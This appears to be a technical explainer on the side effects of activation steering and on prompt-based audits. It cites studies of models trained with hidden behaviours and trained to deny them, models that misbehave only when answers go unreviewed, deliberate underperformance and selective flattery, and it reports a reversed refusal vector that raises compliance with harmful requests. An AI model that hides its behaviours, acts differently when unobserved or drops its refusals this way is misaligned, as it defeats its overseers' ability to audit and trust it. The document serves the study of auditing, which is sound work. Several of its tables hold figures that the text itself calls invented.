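The wording of a prompt also affects how often the side effect appears. A prompt that described quantum mechanics and quantum computing as the model's "strongest interest" led to talk of conquest 21% of the time, compared with 62% for a similar prompt that said the model was "deeply fascinated" by them. If we tested only the first prompt, we could seriously underestimate the side effect.

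### Removing the direction of the second behaviour

The owl vector might have contained a direct push towards acacia trees, in the same way that the made-up German vector contains a push towards formality. To check, Hahm and colleagues built a vector $u$ for the second behaviour and removed its direction from the original vector $v$:

$$\tilde v=v-\frac{v\cdot u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u$$

Removing the formality direction (0, 0, 1) from the made-up vector (3, 0, 1) leaves (3, 0, 0). If the model still wrote formally when steered with the new vector, the third coordinate couldn't be the only cause. The later layers might be producing formal German because the model associates German with formality.

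That is roughly what happened with the planted links. The highest rates went from 60%, 90% and 70% to 70%, 80% and 60%. Each change is one response out of ten, so removing the direction made no clear difference to the highest rates, but the most effective layers and strengths did change.

This test is limited because the vector $u$ is only one estimate of the second behaviour's direction, and other directions might produce the same behaviour. Hahm and colleagues therefore conclude only that overlap between the extracted directions can't fully explain their results.

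### How specific the links are

Hahm and colleagues also studied the links by fine-tuning the models to show one behaviour. Fine-tuning on a love of owls brought out the preference for acacia trees, but a love of eagles did so only 9% of the time and a love of cats never did. If prompts work the same way, a prompt that gets the listed behaviour slightly wrong could miss the side effect.

Links can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After fine-tuning only on rubber-duck explanations, the model recommended whisky 64% of the time, although no document connected the two. A side effect may therefore seem unrelated to the listed behaviour. The researchers tested these chains with fine-tuning, so we don't know whether vectors and prompts also produce such effects.

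All of these links were artificial, and the documents stated them clearly and repeatedly. Links that a model learns from ordinary text may be weaker, and prompts and vectors may not bring them out equally well. Hahm and colleagues leave realistic pretraining data to future work.

### Three likely sources

A side effect can come from the concept itself, from the examples used to build the vector, or from steering too strongly. The cause affects whether a prompt will produce the same side effect.

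If the model links two behaviours, a plain request for one can also produce the other, as with the owls and acacia trees. If the side effect comes from the examples used to build the vector, like the formality in the made-up German vector, a plain request probably won't reproduce it, and the prompt has to specify it separately. *Rogue Scalpel* notes that difference-of-means vectors also pick up differences in format between the two sets of texts.

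Steering a model too strongly can push it off topic or make its text incoherent. Anthropic's 2024 *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* gives an example in which the unsteered model used both "he" and "she". At strength 5, the model discussed gender dynamics in nursing, and at strength 12, it discussed gender representation in education. A prompt could ask for a change of topic like this, but incoherent text is much harder to ask for.

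When Siu and colleagues removed their limit on KL divergence, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination. The increase can't be attributed to steering strength alone, because without the limit their search could also choose a different layer, and two of their methods have no strength setting.

Four tests can help separate the sources. The table shows what we would expect to happen to the side effect if it had only one source.

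| Test | Source: concept | Source: examples | Source: excessive strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the unedited model a plain instruction | Appears | Doesn't appear | Doesn't appear |
| Rebuild the vector from different examples | Stays | Changes or disappears | Stays at the same strength |
| Reduce the strength slightly | Falls along with the listed behaviour | Falls along with the listed behaviour | Falls much faster than the listed behaviour |
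| Add an unrelated vector of the same length | Doesn't appear | Doesn't appear | Similar damage often appears |

The new examples for the second test need to differ in length, tone, topic and format. Akar's two German vectors, which came from different sets of pairs, are a good starting point, but the test would require measuring more than the language of the answers.

PCA and CAA had opposite side effects in Llama, but we can't tell whether the examples were responsible. Besides using different question formats, the two methods computed their vectors differently and added them at different tokens. Isolating the effect of the examples would require changing nothing else.

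The evidence from Hahm and colleagues is clearer because they repeated their steering experiment on the original Qwen3.5-9B. They built the vectors from the same responses and again tried many layers and strengths, but the second behaviours never appeared. Neither the examples nor the strength was therefore enough to cause them. The original model lacked only the training on the characters, which suggests that the links learned in that training caused the second behaviours.

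Some side effects don't fit entirely into one column. Siu and colleagues suggest that models may store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for unrelated concepts overlap. A side effect caused by this overlap could survive a change of examples, like one that comes from the concept, but a plain instruction might not produce it. Removing the second behaviour's direction from the vector would help tell the two apart, because it should weaken a side effect that comes from overlap, whereas the planted links were about as strong after this removal.

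## Using the matching prompt to look for unlisted behaviours

Direct tests of a steered model can only find side effects that someone thought to test for. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored every answer on 67 behaviours, so a change in any other behaviour would have gone unnoticed. The words of a matching prompt don't come from such a list. If a search that started from the steered model returned "Answer in formal German", we would have a new reason to test formality.

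In a prompt-based audit, an auditor looks for unlisted behaviours by reading the matching prompt or testing the unedited model with it. Three arXiv searches found no study that turns a steering vector into a prompt and then uses the prompt this way, but the searches didn't cover blogs or forums. Akar comes closest, but measures only the listed behaviours. Support for the method therefore comes from argument and from evidence from other kinds of audit.

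### Reading the prompt and testing under it

Reading the prompt takes a minute and gives the reader ideas about what to test. This works best when the prompt names the side effect outright, and much less well when the reader has to guess what other behaviours the wording might produce. For example, nobody would guess from Hahm and colleagues' owl prompts that they also bring out a love of acacia trees.

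Ong and colleagues found that such guesses do poorly. They ranked behaviours by how similar their written descriptions were to the steered behaviour's, and compared this ranking with the side effects they had measured. The correlation was only 0.07 to 0.10, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two behaviours also often don't affect each other in the same way. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

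Testing under the prompt means asking the unedited model a broad set of questions with and without the prompt, then comparing the answers. This could reveal unlisted behaviours such as the acacia trees. But generating an answer takes about as much compute with the prompt as with steering, and the prompted answer is less direct evidence about the vector, so testing the steered model is better for anyone who can run it.

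Testing under the prompt makes more sense for an outside auditor who has only a chat window. The vector's owner could give the prompt to the auditor, who could run any test with it but would have to trust the owner's claim that the prompt matches the vector.

### Four outcomes for a behaviour

Suppose we test the German vector and its matching prompt on four other behaviours, with 500 answers in each column. All the numbers are invented.

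| Behaviour | Unedited model, no prompt | Steered model | Unedited model with matching prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | 20% | 50% | 48% |
| Wrong sums | 5% | 30% | 6% |
| Polite opening phrase | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| Medical warnings | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Both models' answers become more formal, so the vector has this side effect and the prompt can reveal it. The two changes must also be in the same direction, because a prompt that made the answers less formal would identify the right behaviour but wrongly suggest that the vector reduces formality.

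Wrong sums become common only in the steered model, so the audit misses this side effect. A better prompt might have revealed it, or there may be no ordinary text that has this effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that steering can push activations away from their normal values, and that the risk grows with steering strength. If this causes the wrong sums, improving the prompt will not reveal the side effect.

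The polite opening is a false alarm, caused by the wording of the prompt. A test of the steered model would rule it out.

Medical warnings do not change in either model. This is evidence against a large change on these questions, but the vector could still have a rare effect, or one on other questions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), for example, tests for weakened safety by running jailbreak attacks on models steered towards traits such as openness. A test set without such attacks might show no change.

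An auditor who tests only the prompted model can't tell whether the steered model has a formal tone, uses the polite opening, gets sums wrong or adds medical warnings. Anything the audit finds is therefore a suspicion until someone checks the steered model, and finding nothing is only weak evidence that the vector has no side effects.

The prompted model can also misrepresent how strong a steering effect is. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering for hallucination scored more than 60 points higher than prompting for it. For some roles, such as Marie Curie or a doctor, steering scored 40 to 60 points lower. These prompts were not fitted to the vectors, so a matching prompt should give a better estimate, but its strength still needs checking for each behaviour.

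### The search target limits what the audit can find

If a search scores prompts only by how often the answers are in German, adding the word "formal" does not in itself raise the score. The prompt it returns will reproduce the vector's other effects only by chance, or because the model associates them with German, as it associated owls with acacia trees.

Adding "formal" to the prompt improves its match to the vector in a search that compares next-token probabilities. In the earlier example with "Sie" and "du", it reduced the divergence at the word for "you" by 0.149 nats. It can also improve the match in a search that compares activations, if the vector's push towards formality shows up at the layers and positions the search compares.

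*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2.5-7B made every type of jailbreak attack tested more successful. Its results suggest that the part of a vector that weakens safety is geometrically separable from the part that produces the intended behaviour. If so, a prompt could match the intended behaviour without reproducing the damage to safety.

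Akar reversed a refusal vector so that it made Gemma-2-2B refuse less, then used different search targets to find suffixes that would replace the vector. The table shows two measures on the same 22 harmful requests.

| | Avoids refusal phrases | Complies, according to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 18 of 22 | 11 of 22 |
| Suffix that matches steered activations | 20 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
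| Suffix that matches the angle with the vector, all template tokens | 22 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Suffix that matches the angle with the vector, last template token | 22 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Suffix that produces a fixed opening phrase | 8 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

Suppose the vector's only listed behaviour had been "avoids refusal phrases". By that measure, the suffix that matches the angle at the last token would look like an excellent replacement for the vector. An auditor who tested the suffix would find that the model complied with 1 of 22 requests, while Akar's four models complied with 1 to 3 without steering. The auditor would conclude that the vector only changes the wording of refusals, even though the steered model complied with half the requests.

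The suffix that matches the full activations comes closer, but it still gets compliance on only 6 of the 22 requests, about half the vector's 11. With so few requests, that difference could be chance, though the difference between 11 and 1 almost certainly isn't.

We also can't tell from a low loss which behaviours the prompt has kept. In the searches with a midway rewrite, Akar saw no strong difference between the losses for German and for refusal, yet the German suffixes worked far better. Akar warns that a suffix can match the target activations closely and still fail to produce the behaviour.

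Each target has gaps of its own. Matching activations at the template tokens can miss what a vector does later in the answer. Matching the steered answers covers those effects, but gives little weight to rare ones. If the steered model adds a warning to 1% of its answers and the prompted model to 0.1%, the divergence at that token is

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999}=0.014 \text{ nats}$$

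This is about a tenth of what "formal" gained, and a search could easily lose it among larger differences.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

The closest evidence on how well auditors find unlisted behaviours comes from models trained to misbehave. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models were also trained not to admit to the behaviour.

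Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
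| Writing the user's next message, with inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that someone else began, with inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools give the audited model many varied inputs and need no access to its activations. Most of the gains came on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. No tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group of models, which were trained on example conversations and more strongly trained not to confess.

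A matching prompt could help find unlisted behaviours if it named a context that nobody had thought to try. Something similar happened in an audit of a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When it had the model write messages as the user, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor could then test that context, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

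An auditor can also misinterpret an accurate clue. Summaries from Petri described one model's growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the auditor took it for sycophancy. Misleading clues also took up the auditor's time, because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. Odd words left over from a prompt search could distract an auditor in the same way.

We can learn little about false alarms from these success rates. Each model has one planted behaviour and the auditor makes ten guesses, so a run counts as a full success even if nine guesses are wrong. The models also kept any quirks they had before the training, so some of the guesses marked wrong may have been true.

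Human auditors have had mixed results too. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. In another exercise, by Taylor and colleagues, testing models from the outside wasn't enough to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

Comparing each model with a clean version gives a better idea of how often false alarms occur. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers, and five matching controls without this hidden behaviour. They tried ten prompting attacks on each model and collected 100 answers per attack. Signs of the behaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the two groups. An auditor who looked only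 at the models with the hidden behaviour might have counted some of those signs as discoveries.

Automated searches can find prompts that people would miss. Kane and colleagues describe a large search by Chowdhury and colleagues that repeatedly modified prompts to bring out unexpected behaviour. It found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs.

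Kane and colleagues then checked this result by fine-tuning a randomly chosen 5% of the trainable parameters on obvious examples of each behaviour. The false claims about code reached 64% of the level produced by fine-tuning all the trainable parameters, and the other two behaviours stayed at zero. This check could help when a prompt suggests a side effect but nobody knows which questions trigger it, though it would first need testing on steered models.

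We can't assume these detection rates hold for steering vectors. A vector's side effects may be easier to find because nobody has trained the model to hide them. But they may be harder to recognise, since a planted behaviour is usually one distinctive habit, while a vector can cause many small changes.

### How many answers a direct test needs

If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, we need

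$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

| How often the behaviour appears | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Seeing the behaviour once is enough to attribute it to steering only if the unedited model never does it. If steering raises its rate from 0.5% to 1%, we need about 4,700 answers from each of the steered and unedited models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

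In a broad but practical test for side effects, Ong and colleagues steered three models with 47 to 52 vectors each. For each vector, they asked 96 questions and sampled four answers to each question at each of five steering strengths, for a total of 1,920 answers. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. A typical vector significantly changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its own. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007.

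A single pattern, mostly a shift towards more elaborate or more terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these changes, so an audit that reported 30 side effects might have found only a few distinct ones. The judge model is another weak point, because people rating the answers blind agreed with its ordering for only 4 of the 15 main behaviours they checked.

### When a hint from the prompt is worth having

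If the matching prompt hints at a side effect, we can choose relevant questions and find the effect with fewer answers. Suppose a vector adds an unnecessary warning to 20% of answers about medicine, and 5% of the questions in a broad test are about medicine. The warning then appears in 1% of all answers, so we need 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the prompt mentions medical warnings, we can ask only medical questions and need 14 answers for the same chance.

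A hint also reduces the number of behaviours to test. With 67 tests at the 5% level, we would expect about three false alarms even if the vector had no side effects. With a strict correction for this, each test needs about 2.3 times as many answers to detect the same change. If we use the prompt to pick one behaviour, we can skip the correction, as long as we test that behaviour on new answers.

But finding the prompt costs something too. Let $N$ be the number of answers for direct testing, $m$ the number for testing the hint, and $c$ the cost of finding the prompt, also counted in answers. If we try the hint first and fall back on direct testing when it's wrong, the hint saves money on average if its chance of being right, $q$, satisfies

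$$q>\frac{c+m}{N}$$

Suppose a writing model produces the prompt from 100 steered and 100 unsteered answers, so $c$ is 200 if we don't count scoring its proposals. In the medical example, the hint has to be right more than 72% of the time. If medical questions make up only 0.5% of the test, the warning appears in 0.1% of answers, so direct testing takes 2,995 answers and the hint has to be right only 7% of the time.

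So hints seem most valuable for side effects that are rare overall but common in some narrow context. But the warning has to appear in the steered answers that the writing model reads. At a rate of 1%, the chance of that is 63%, which is below the 72% we need. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 9.5%, so the hint is barely worth using even if the writing model never misses a warning. Once a warning has appeared in a steered answer, a careful reader could have found it without any prompt.

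A prompt based on activations could get around this limit. A vector that adds warnings to medical answers also changes the activations when the question is about cooking, even if no warning appears. If a search could turn that change into the prompt "Warn about health risks", we would learn of the side effect without asking any medical questions. Next-token probabilities offer some of the same advantage, because we can see a 1% chance of a warning starting at a given word even when the model doesn't write one.

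Akar's search for a matching prompt takes a lot of compute, and the result is mostly uninterpretable. The search tries 128,000 candidate suffixes for one prompt. At 50 tokens each, that is 6.4 million tokens, about a hundred times as many as in 300 answers of 200 tokens, though a model reads tokens faster than it writes them. Machine-generated descriptions of the vector are meant to give the same information and take very little compute per vector once someone has trained the describing model, but they also invent details.

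Ong and colleagues offer another source of hints, a method for forecasting a new vector's side effects without steering the model. They use unsteered answers to learn how a change at one layer usually carries over to a later one, and which directions in that later layer are associated with each behaviour. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects. For the largest predicted effects, they were right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68–78% of the time. The forecasts cover only behaviours on a list, so they wouldn't suggest unlisted ones, but they would be a better guide to which listed behaviours to test first than guessing from the wording of a prompt.

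Matching prompts may be more useful for vectors that have no label. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post, found vectors by looking for small edits that greatly change a model's later activations, without choosing a behaviour in advance. Two of the vectors made Qwen-14B-Chat treat an ambiguous question, such as how to mine for diamonds, as one about a fantasy game. A matching prompt that mentioned such a game would explain many strange answers at once. The post argues for searching with edits because they may reach behaviours that prompts have trouble bringing out, so some of these vectors might have no matching prompt.

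### An experiment that would test the whole method

To find out whether prompt-based audits work, we could hide a known side effect in a steering vector and see whether auditors find it.

1. Build a German vector and 20 others, each for a different behaviour, such as flattery or giving medical warnings.
2. Make 40 steered models. Twenty use the German vector plus one of the others, and 20 use the German vector plus a random vector of the same length.
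3. Test all 40 on a broad list of behaviours, to confirm that the hidden behaviours appear and to record any other changes.
4. Have people who don't know which models contain a hidden behaviour search for the matching prompts. Run separate searches that match the rate of German, the steered activations and the steered answers.
5. Give each prompt to auditors who know only that the vector is supposed to produce German. They may report up to three other behaviours per model.

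The third step matters because the German vector will have side effects of its own, and an auditor who reports one of them is right. Recall is the share of the 20 hidden behaviours that the auditors find. Precision is the share of all their reports that the broad test confirms.

Other auditors should get something else instead of the prompt, with the same total budget. About 2,000 answers per vector would be close to what Ong and colleagues used. The budget has to include the compute used to find the prompt and a share of the compute used to train any model that describes vectors. The table shows one possible set of results, all invented.

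| What the auditors receive | Hidden behaviours found | Recall | Reports | Confirmed reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the label "German" | 2 of 20 | 10% | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Prompt that matches the rate of German | 2 of 20 | 10% | 80 | 36 | 45% |
| Prompt that matches steered activations | 6 of 20 | 30% | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Prompt that matches steered answers | 9 of 20 | 45% | 75 | 45 | 60% |
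| Pairs of steered and unsteered answers | 10 of 20 | 50% | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Machine description of the vector | 7 of 20 | 35% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| The steered model itself | 14 of 20 | 70% | 90 | 81 | 90% |

The auditors who see only the label provide a baseline for guessing. A precision of 40% is about what someone would get by picking behaviours at random from the list used by Ong and colleagues, who found significant side effects in 33–50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested. It would be fairer to count only large changes, or to judge the methods mainly on the hidden behaviours.

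In these invented results, the prompt that matches steered answers is much more useful than the label alone. If the two were equally useful, a gap as large as 9 against 2 would arise only about 3% of the time. But auditors who read pairs of answers do just as well, so turning the answers into a prompt has added nothing. The prompt would justify the extra work only if it beat the answer pairs, which it might do because people can check each of its words by deleting it and measuring the match again.

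Twenty hidden behaviours are also too few to compare the better methods. A gap as large as 14 against 9 would arise by chance about one time in five. Running every method on the same 40 models would help by letting us compare the methods case by case, but a serious test would still need more hidden behaviours.

The experiment should vary how often the hidden behaviour appears. If it appears in 30% of answers, nine answers from the steered model are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it, so direct testing should easily outperform prompts that match activations. If it appears in only 0.1%, there is a 14% chance of missing it even in 2,000 answers. If the matching prompts have an advantage, it should appear at these low rates.

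A hidden vector can stand in for a side effect, but it may be easier to find than a real one because it is a separate addition designed to produce a recognisable behaviour. Some test cases should therefore use a single vector built from examples with an accidental difference, and others should use vectors strong enough to damage the model's arithmetic. If direct tests detect that damage but the prompts never reveal it, we would know how much a prompt-based audit misses even when it otherwise works.
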